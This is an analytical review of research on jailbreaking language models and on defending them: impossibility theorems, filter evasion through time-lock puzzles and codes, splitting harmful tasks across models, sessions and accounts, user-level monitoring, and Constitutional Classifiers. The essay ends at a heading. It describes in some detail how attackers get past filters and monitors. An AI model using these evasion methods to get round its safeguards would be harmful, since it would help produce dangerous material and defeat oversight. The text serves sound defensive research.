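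The proof also requires the two components to remain distinguishable, so that every new sentence adds evidence. If the harmless component adapts to the preceding text, the two may grow more alike as the prompt gets longer. Suppose that the first sentence multiplies the odds of the harmful component by e, and that each later sentence contributes half as much as the one before on a logarithmic scale. Together, the sentences can multiply the odds by no more than e², or about 7.4. A component that started at one in a million would never get past about seven in a million, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues can relax their requirement to allow some slower declines in evidence, which changes their result for prompt length, but some lower limit on the evidence has to remain.

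Their experiments support the theory for one model and two mild kinds of bad behaviour. Since they could not extract a harmful component from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. The ordinary chat version became disagreeable after about three sentences of text written by this copy, close to the length the theory predicted. A standard protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They got similar results with hostility to immigration. However, the copy helped a great deal, and someone attacking a closed model through a chat window wouldn't have one. The tests are also weak evidence about requests for dangerous knowledge, which refusal training targets much more heavily than disagreeable opinions.

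In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, Wolf and colleagues state that a sufficiently long prompt can always misalign a model whose weights stay fixed, but they leave out the conditions on this main finding. They also suggest that changing a model's activations while it runs "might remedy" the weakness. The theorem is best read as a proof that some prompt can always misalign a model that meets its conditions, and nobody has shown that all useful models must meet them.

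### How far an attacker can move the answer

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) does not assume a persistent harmful component. It divides each prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know, and a query, which is how they ask. The attacker may change the query but must keep the concept. For instance, asking for the same dangerous instructions inside an imaginary world changes only the query.

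For any given prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Su and colleagues divide this space into two zones. In the harmful zone, the total probability of harmful answers is at least p, and in the safety zone it is lower. They set p very low because someone who can keep asking needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer.

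Their main assumptions are that refusal training leaves harmful answers possible, however unlikely, and that an attacker can move the point by up to a distance ε towards the harmful zone by rewording the query. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in the previous theorem.) They prove that the attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ(a) is a number between 0 and 1 that gets closer to 1 when there are more harmful answers or the attacker can move the point further. The number γₛ measures how densely training packs models into the part of the safety zone the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread over the whole space.

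The guarantee depends almost entirely on γₛ. Suppose that 1 − Φ(a) is one in a million. If γₛ is 10, the attacker succeeds at least 99.999% of the time. If γₛ is a million, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, so it guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that jailbreaks are likely as long as training has not concentrated models in "an extremely safe area". Refusal training is an attempt to concentrate them there, and the theorem does not rule out that it will succeed.

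Su and colleagues doubt that safety training can rule out harmful answers, because these can take an enormous number of forms and people can't write enough safe answers to match them. This argument isn't decisive, because training doesn't spread probability evenly over the possible answers. A single refusal can receive 99.9% of the probability while millions of harmful answers share the rest. The hard part is keeping the probability on the refusal when an attacker rewords the request, and the theorem assumes that rewording can shift it.

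The same researchers improved refusal training by changing a penalty that developers use to keep a model useful. The penalty normally discourages the model from straying too far from an earlier version of itself. But the earlier version can still give harmful answers, and the penalty helps to preserve them. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues instead compared the new model's behaviour with how the earlier version responded when the prompt began with a reminder to be ethical. Across 11 types of test, ranging from plain requests to automated attacks, the harmful prompts' average success rate fell from 42% to 37%. On another set of requests it fell from 28% to 21%. The model scored 6.6 for general helpfulness, slightly below the 6.8 it scored with ordinary training. These are modest gains on a small model, and they don't show how much a better method could achieve.

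### Gödel's theorem and the limits of guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) criticises the theorem of Wolf and colleagues for relying on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that publishes guidance on AI security. His own proof assumes only that AI systems compute, and adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

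Vassilev imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. A lab's policy blocks infinitely many prompts. For any blocked prompt x and a large number n, Vassilev considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

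Now suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. One could then write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs the prompt that proof is about. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. For a large enough n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program shorter than n bits can output. This is a contradiction, so for such an n the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

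The argument goes back to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and is sound for unlimited prompts, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker fails to prove a fact about the length of computer programs, though it may still easily recognise that the prompt x is harmful. In the proof, x comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. If a lab blocked every prompt, no harmful one would get through, yet the checker would still be unable to prove the statement about program length.

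A safeguard can also work without proof of harm by blocking whatever it cannot show to be harmless, though it will then turn away some honest users. How many it must turn away is a serious question that Vassilev's theorem does not address.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The proof has two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false. He counts the checker's failure to prove that statement as confirming the theorem, but failing to prove a false statement is not a weakness in the checker.

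He recommends that labs keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules, since an attack that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. This advice does not depend on the proof. He also notes that the theorem does not show attackers how to construct a successful prompt.

### Learning from the prompt as a source of weakness

Philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that the weakness comes from what makes language models useful. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, does not offer a mathematical proof. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

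1. Language models are useful largely because they can learn a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt.
2. Learning from a prompt works much like a temporary round of fine-tuning.
3. Refusal training makes harmful behaviour less likely, but the model keeps the underlying ability.
4. A prompt can therefore undo refusal training for as long as the conversation lasts.
5. Developers cannot prevent this without weakening the ability that makes the models useful.

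Making a model safer against adversarial prompts would then always make it less capable. Millière adds that models can imitate many kinds of people, which gives an attacker a quick way to bring out unwanted behaviour. He also expects the problem to grow as models accept longer prompts, because an attacker has more room to teach them.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the experiments on many-shot jailbreaking support the fourth. The evidence for the second comes mostly from mathematical work on very simple models, and Millière grants that the results may not apply to real ones. For the third, he cites Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on only 100 harmful questions and answers and found that it then produced harmful content in over 99% of tests. If so little training restores an ability, the earlier safety training had probably not removed it.

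The fifth premise is the weakest because it assumes that a developer can only keep or weaken a model's ability to learn from prompts as a whole. A model might be able to learn translation from examples in a prompt but not learn to answer questions about explosives the same way. People often learn selectively like this. Harmful and harmless learning from prompts follow similar power laws, which supports Millière's argument, but this pattern may not hold for models that researchers haven't tested.

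If usefulness and vulnerability were tightly linked, models of similar ability should be about equally easy to jailbreak. Newer models allow a rough check of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can both follow long and complicated instructions, but the rewritten requests of Galisai and colleagues worked about eight times as often on Gemini. Differences in ability can't plausibly explain such a gap, so developers seem to have a good deal of room to improve safety before usefulness suffers. The comparison doesn't show whether developers could reduce the success rate to zero.

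Millière calls the problem "intrinsically difficult" to solve without severely undermining what the models can do, but he does not claim it is impossible. He allows that the link between learning from prompts and vulnerability may not be a necessary one, and that a future system with a different design might resist today's attacks, though he sees no guarantee of this.

### Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness

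Millière's later paper, *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), focuses more on competing goals. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. Wei and colleagues had already found that attackers exploit such conflicts. Millière asks why models handle them so much worse than people do.

He borrows a distinction from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross between duties that each carry some weight by themselves and what a person ought to do after weighing them in a particular situation. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a duty to turn up, but if they could prevent a serious accident on the way, their duty to do that outweighs the promise. Psychologists describe a similar division between quick intuitive reactions and slower reflection, which can notice a conflict and overrule the first reaction.

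According to Millière, language models lack a robust ability of this second kind. Training gives them a tendency to help and a tendency to avoid harm, and the wording of the prompt determines which prevails. He calls this shallow alignment, using the term more broadly than Qi and colleagues, who meant that refusals depend on the first few tokens of the response.

Some jailbreaks justify a request with a story that no adult would believe. Millière says models can usually recognise such a story as implausible when asked directly, which counts against the view that these attacks work simply because models fail to see through the story. Other attacks use stories that could well be true. A student might really be preparing for a debate and want help with a one-sided case for a hateful position. Even a model that judged this story correctly would face a conflict, because helping the student would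 still mean writing hateful material.

If Millière is right, better reasoning should help models resist adversarial prompts. Grok resisted Conley and Chang's conversational attacks better with its reasoning mode on, but many still succeeded, which supports Millière's view that reasoning models have not solved the problem. He also warns that explicit reasoning may create new vulnerabilities.

Millière also concedes that people are not immune to such manipulation. Con artists exploit a victim's wish to be helpful, and reflection doesn't always protect the victim. A model that deliberated as well as a careful person would presumably be harder to fool, but it would sometimes be fooled. Millière calls existing training methods "a nonstarter for the prevention of misuse", which is too strong if prevention can mean making attacks rare or difficult. His argument is more convincing as a diagnosis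 of what present methods lack, and it suggests that developers could try to train models to deliberate better.

### The alignment paradox

Better alignment might make a model easier to misuse. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that a model has to represent the difference between good and bad behaviour to behave well. The more sharply it separates the two, the easier it may be for an attacker to switch it from good behaviour to bad without changing anything else.

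West and Aydin describe three ways to do this. Someone with access to a model's internal activity can push it along the direction that separates good from bad, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusals. Someone who can only send prompts can try to bring out the opposite of the behaviour the developer wanted. The third method edits the model's answers instead of changing the model. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence so that it justified Russia's attack on Ukraine, but it did rewrite a justification as a neutral sentence. An attacker could collect many such pairs and train a second model to reverse the change.

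The editing method works for propaganda, where the attacker wants the same facts with a different slant. It would be of little use to someone who wants instructions that the model has withheld, because an editor can't restore the missing information.

For prompts, the paradox relies on the formula of Wolf and colleagues, in which the attacker needs about ln(1/α)/β sentences. Training that makes harmful behaviour rarer reduces α, which lengthens the prompt required. But if the same training also makes harmful text easier to distinguish from harmless text, it raises β, which shortens the prompt. If training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million and raises β from 1 to 5, the number of sentences the attacker needs falls from about seven to about three.

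The fivefold increase is based on Wolf and colleagues, who estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat version of Llama 2 as in the version without alignment training. They present this as a hint and leave the general claim as an open conjecture, whereas West and Aydin describe it as theoretical and empirical evidence for their dilemma. The comparison covers one family of models and two kinds of behaviour. The version without alignment training was also easy to provoke, so it is hardly an example of a safer model.

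The paradox fits the experiments poorly if it is read as a general rule. In several comparisons, the models that refused plain requests most reliably were also among the hardest to jailbreak. West and Aydin say only that better alignment "may" make misuse easier, which is a possible side effect of some training methods. Developers could test for it by measuring whether a new round of training makes successful attacks shorter or easier to find.

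### Which standards of prevention the arguments reach

The arguments mainly concern the strictest standard of prevention, that no harmful prompt ever works. They give reasons to doubt that any lab will meet this standard with present methods, but none proves that every useful system must fail it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim to meet it, so even a proof would do little to settle the dispute over whether they can prevent misuse.

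The theorem of Wolf and colleagues might also apply to universal jailbreaks. If a model's harmful component would help with any cyberattack, a prompt that brought it out could make the model help with cyberattacks of every kind. This would hold only for a model that met the theorem's conditions, and a separate classifier might still block the answers. Su and colleagues consider one harmful concept at a time, so the jailbreaks they describe could be narrow.

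None of these arguments establishes how hard an attack would be. A 20-sentence prompt is short, but the formula can't be used to work out how long it would take to find the right 20 sentences, and the proof draws them from a harmful component that real attackers can't access. Whether the remaining harm is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers they get, which none of these theories covers.

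## Why harmful requests are hard to tell from harmless ones

Classifiers can stop dangerous answers that refusal training lets through, but only if they recognise the request or the answer as harmful. This can be difficult in software security, for example, because a request to find a program's flaws looks the same from a programmer as from an attacker. Researchers call knowledge and tools with both good and bad uses "dual-use". Attackers can also make a harmful request harder to recognise by disguising it or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

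### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Large classifiers are slow and expensive to run, so labs usually make them much smaller than the models they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models an attacker can exploit this difference in size. The filters it studies are classifiers that check prompts or answers without access to the model's internal activity.

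The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get a number n, then picks a starting number. The solver squares the starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps, or share them among many computers, without knowing the two primes. The maker, who knows them, can take a shortcut.

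Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so n is 33, and the solver must square 2 five times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The maker instead divides 2⁵ by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20, which leaves 12, and then works out that 2¹² leaves 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves nothing with such small numbers. If t is a billion, however, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications even when n is 600 digits long.

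An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with a key that is the solution to a puzzle. With some extra processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits. Programs that generate text use random digits to choose each word, so the attacker runs an ordinary text generator with these digits instead. The result reads like an honest user's prompt. The model that receives it recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle can't tell the digits from truly random ones, so it can't tell the prompt from an honest user's either.

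Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model on which this attack defeats every filter that runs much faster than the model. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer would break the puzzles based on primes, but other kinds may survive one. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them, as long as the rewriting leaves the hidden digits recoverable.

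Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. The model hides harmful material in an innocent-looking answer, behind a puzzle that takes more time to solve than the filter has. The result matters only when the harm is hard to see in the answer itself. If a user can read the instructions for an attack, so can a filter, and they agree that filtering is then trivial. They have in mind answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

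### How closely real models resemble the proof

The model in the proof has a special mode for recovering hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues do not claim that any existing model has such a mode. They argue that one counterexample is enough, because a regulator who can't inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works on every model. This is a good reason for regulators not to rely on filters alone. A lab is in a better position because it needs a filter only for its own model and can design the two together.

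A user would normally have to tell an existing model how to decode a hidden request, and a filter can check for those instructions. Small filters still often miss disguised requests. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two filters, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma. Llama Guard let through 34% of them and ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were encoded or encrypted in five simple ways, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. Both filters date from 2024 and are far smaller than leading models, so these results are weak evidence about the classifiers that labs now use. Ball and colleagues tested a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on only two examples.

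The theorems also do not cover classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Once a model has decoded a harmful request hidden in a prompt, its activations may show that the request is harmful.

Ball and colleagues prove that a filter can't be guaranteed to work if it is designed without access to the model's internals and uses much less computing time than the model. They also conclude that labs must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes well beyond the proof, which compares the computing time that a filter and a model use on a prompt, not how a lab divides its whole budget. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), draws the even broader philosophical conclusion stated in its title.

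### Judging a text by its meaning

More computing power might not make filters reliable. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably block text based on its meaning. Part of their argument is that a filter meant to stop a model from writing malicious software has to predict what each program will do when someone runs it. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a particular way.

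Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. As with Vassilev's theorem, a lab can also block whatever its filter can't judge. Detection is still difficult in practice, as antivirus companies know from long experience with criminals who write programs to avoid it.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, because of codes, a filter's only consistent policies are to allow all answers or none. An encrypted answer is as harmful as the original if the user has the key, but a filter cannot detect which codes a user has. Almost any sentence could be a forbidden one in code. For example, "The shop opens at nine" might stand for a step in an attack. A filter that has to block every text that could have a forbidden meaning to somebody must therefore block everything.

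This standard of harm is impractical. A code is useless to the user unless the model can write in it, so the user usually has to explain it in the prompt, where a safeguard may detect it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about codes does not cover safeguards that consider the prompt and answer together, or that examine the model's internal activity, so it is most relevant to filters that check only answers.

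### Facts the model never sees

Even a filter that understood every text perfectly would lack facts from outside the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The e-mail might contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a request to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing e-mails only by refusing to write e-mails at all.

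Companies sometimes hire penetration testers to send their staff imitation phishing emails. When a tester asks an AI to write one, the prompt can be identical to a criminal's.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading posts on social media had 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. On biological weapons, they argue that information about pathogens is easy to find, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most questions about these steps concern biology in general. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a terrorist. They compare building a model nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't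 be used for bad things".

They say this argument applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also make exceptions for content that is objectionable however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They see some use for alignment, but want the main defences to be outside the model, for example in e-mail scanners. They expect monitoring to work better than judging one prompt at a time, because an analyst who reviews an account can read hundreds of requests and may even have evidence from the attack itself.

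### Requests with few innocent readings

The argument from missing context is weaker for requests that few honest people make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask for help with a business e-mail and 100 of them are planning to phish. To stop those 100, a lab would have to turn away 999,900 honest users. Now suppose that 1,000 people ask how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and 10 of them want a weapon. The model still can't identify the 10, but refusing all 1,000 is justified because it would turn away only 990 honest people and could prevent a mass killing. The lab could still give access to the researchers among those 990 after checking their identity.

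Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning in another case. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, then corrected themselves because a model can't know whether the subject has consented. They still think refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off. The remaining disagreement about weapons is largely over how many harmless questions a lab would have to refuse along with the dangerous ones.

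In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol usually handled the most severe prompts safely and rarely refused harmless questions. This suggests that a model can make fairly few mistakes in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The tests are weaker evidence that it can detect misuse by someone who asks only ordinary questions and combines the answers.

In computer security, hardly any honest user needs software that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom, but many need to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in their own server. The stricter a lab sets its classifier's threshold, the more of these defenders it will turn away along with the attackers.

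### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

A user whose request would be refused can instead ask for its parts, a technique researchers call decomposition. *LLM Censorship* gives the example of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its components also appear in ordinary programs, such as the file encryption in backup software. If the user asks for each component in a separate conversation, each prompt and answer may look harmless.

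In principle, a model that could only answer "yes" or "no" could still leak any text one binary digit at a time, though a page of 2,000 characters would take about 16,000 questions. A more realistic limit, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, is that the user has to know how to put the parts together. The letters of the alphabet, for example, are all the parts of a written bomb recipe, but only someone who already knew the recipe could arrange them. Splitting a harmful request into harmless ones is therefore most dangerous when the parts are hard to produce and easy to assemble.

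An attacker can also have a second model turn harmless output into something harmful. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that often accepted them. In one experiment, they set 300 tasks, each of which was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw that an attacker might slip into public software. They asked Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, for secure code, which is a harmless request, and had a weaker model add the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and had the flaw.

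Claude 3 Opus never succeeded by itself. The table compares the weaker models' best results on their own with their results when Claude wrote the original code.

| Weaker model | Success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The jump from 3% to 43%, which the paper emphasises, was the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B and Mixtral could already do about a quarter of the tasks without help, and Mixtral gained little from Claude.

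The other code experiment used 130 hacking tasks that are harder for a person to divide up. The weaker model generated related but harmless programming problems, Claude solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% to 22%, and Mistral 7B's from 2% to 5%. In both experiments, success generally increased when either model was more capable. The tasks were artificial and no security expert checked the results, but Jones and colleagues did not tune their attacks to raise the judge's scores, so the larger gains are probably real.

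"Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" concludes that even a perfectly aligned model can help an attacker without ever giving a harmful answer, because the attacker can give the harmless parts of a task to a strong aligned model and the harmful parts to a weaker model that won't refuse them. This is convincing for tasks in which the hard part is harmless. For example, writing a working web application takes more skill than adding a security flaw to it. In other tasks, the hardest step may itself be dangerous, and splitting the task then leaves at least one part that the strong model should refuse.

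Later researchers have extended these tests to agents. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers used a language model to split each of 253 harmful agent tasks into three to nine parts. They then had three safety classifiers judge each part on its own to check that it looked harmless.

### Measuring what the answers add up to

An attacker can piece together dangerous information from answers that are each harmless, and counting harmful answers will miss this. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) measured how much an attacker learned. A small model took multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, split each into simpler questions for a larger model, and used the replies to choose an answer. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, screened every question and reply.

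If the small model gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ before the attack and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up confident of the right answer. A rise from 10% to 90% counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. Llama Guard raised an average of about a third of a flag per decomposition attack and 1.15 flags per jailbreak. Each attack typically took six exchanges. Decomposition also leaked more in the three other comparisons, which covered chemistry and a second attacking model, though the difference for Mistral 7B on chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

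Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any guarantee against such leaks must limit what honest users learn when their questions overlap with an attacker's. They consider a safeguard that withholds answers at random. Suppose that one answer could leak as much as 1 unit, and the lab wants to guarantee that ten answers together leak no more than 0.1 on average. If the leaks are independent, each answer may leak only 0.01 on average, so the lab can release it just 1% of the time, even to an honest user. Other safeguards may withhold less, but they can't avoid limiting honest users. The guarantee is for the worst possible attacker, and a lab that only wanted to make attacks harder could withhold much less.

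The questions in this experiment may not have been very dangerous. They came from a public set that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without refusing more than 99.9% of the time, according to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), so an attacker would hardly need to split them up to get an answer.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that Claude refused, weak models usually got wrong, and strong models with looser safeguards all answered the same way. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The attacker could query the strong model 12 times per question and used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to split the question and combine the replies. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly with the best jailbreak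 and the best form of decomposition for each model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Decomposition, or splitting up a request, had the clearest advantage against GPT-5, the model that best resisted the jailbreaks. This suggests that attackers will have more incentive to split up their requests as labs get better at stopping jailbreaks. When a model did not refuse a direct question, splitting the question made the results worse, so the gains came from avoiding refusals rather than from giving the model more chances to reason.

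The jump from 1% to 51% exaggerates what the attacker gained from GPT-5, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The small model alone did about as well as guessing, which would be 25% if each question had four options. Doubling that score is still a substantial improvement, but 50 questions are a small sample, and no biologist checked the answers. The researchers instead took agreement among models as a sign that an answer was correct. GPT-5 also refused about half of the supposedly harmless parts, so a model may be able to resist decomposition to some extent without knowing the user's purpose.

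### Watching users instead of single prompts

Brown and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish parts of dangerous questions from similar parts of permitted ones. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen dangerous prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard 3 scored 60% on questions split into parts and 71% on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 76% and 89%.

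The parts of a harmful request are easier to recognise together. The researchers built a monitor that kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%, which suggests that the judge must be capable enough to work out how the prompts fit together.

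Attackers can hide the prompts that would reveal their intent among harmless ones. If a monitor reads only a user's latest requests, enough filler will push the earlier ones out of view. Keeping the most suspicious prompts in view helps, but heavy use of filler still caused many more false alarms. When attackers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 100 of a million users are attackers, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users.

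Several groups have proposed better ways to connect related requests. *Magnet* (2026) would track the capabilities a user builds up over many conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) searches earlier prompts for ones that serve the same goal, even if they share little wording. Its experiments suggest that splitting requests can work better on more capable models, but they don't show how common such attacks are, because the researchers had no access to the labs' records. Brown and colleagues say the labs' own misuse reports describe attackers who work this way.

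Alarms must also come in time, since they are of little use once the attacker has the last piece of a split-up task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on artificial records of agents at work. When attackers had split up a task, monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm during the harmful stretch in only 33% to 50% of harmful cases.

An attacker can split a harmful task into parts and spread them across several accounts, so the lab may not know that the requests come from the same person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for patterns across accounts. In tests with simulated users, it detected misuse up to 31% faster than well-tuned ordinary monitors.

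If nothing connects the accounts an attacker uses to split up a task, no monitor can solve the problem completely. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers an attacker whose requests come from new accounts that look just like those of new honest users. The lab has to treat both groups alike, so it can block more attacks only by blocking more honest requests. If it blocks 5% of these requests at random and the attacker needs six parts, all six get through on the first try 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If the attacker can retry each blocked part once from another new account, the chance rises to 98.5%. A lab can lower these odds by making new accounts harder to get or easier to link, for example by checking customers' identities, but an attacker can still divide the work among several companies that don't compare their records.

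## Experiments with defences

A lab that can't recognise every harmful request may still stop most of them, or make the rest too much work to get through. Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers have tested several defences meant to do this. The results depend heavily on whether the attackers could adapt to the defence and how long they kept trying.

### Refusals the model reasons about

Unlike early chatbots, which began answering at once, newer models first write out their reasoning about a request, called a chain of thought. OpenAI trains its models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and those that score well are strengthened. According to OpenAI, a model that reasons can apply specific safety rules to a request before answering, which makes it harder to trick. In principle, it could notice that an odd formatting instruction serves only to prevent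 a refusal. Millière thought that earlier models lacked this kind of deliberation.

Conley and Chang's comparison of Grok with and without reasoning suggests that reasoning does help. OpenAI instead compared successive models. On cybersecurity prompts from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% for safe replies, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5. Both models reason before they answer, so this improvement isn't evidence that reasoning helps.

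OpenAI trains its models to refuse biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that a prompt that defeats one safeguard is less likely to defeat the other. Suppose that each safeguard lets through 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they fail on the same prompts, 10% still do.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Refusal training leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to persuade. Anthropic added separate classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained in four steps:

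1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers of both kinds.
3. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques.
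4. They fine-tuned two language models on the results, one to judge prompts and the other to judge answers.

After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker who gets past the model's usual opening refusal still has to get the rest of the answer past the classifier. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new training examples from it.

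Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports included all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, no participant got more than six answers, even with all their methods combined.

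This is strong evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. The scoring also had weaknesses. In many of the highest-scoring reports, testers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drawn out very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

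They also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different safeguards switched on. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The initial 16% was low because attackers had altered many of the questions, but the classifiers still reduced the success rate far more than refusal training did.

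Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, based on a smaller model and aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The tests included new kinds of jailbreak, some designed to get past classifiers, but the bounty hunters never attacked this version. They spent their thousands of hours attacking the earlier one, which did not have the low refusal rate.

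### A cheaper second generation

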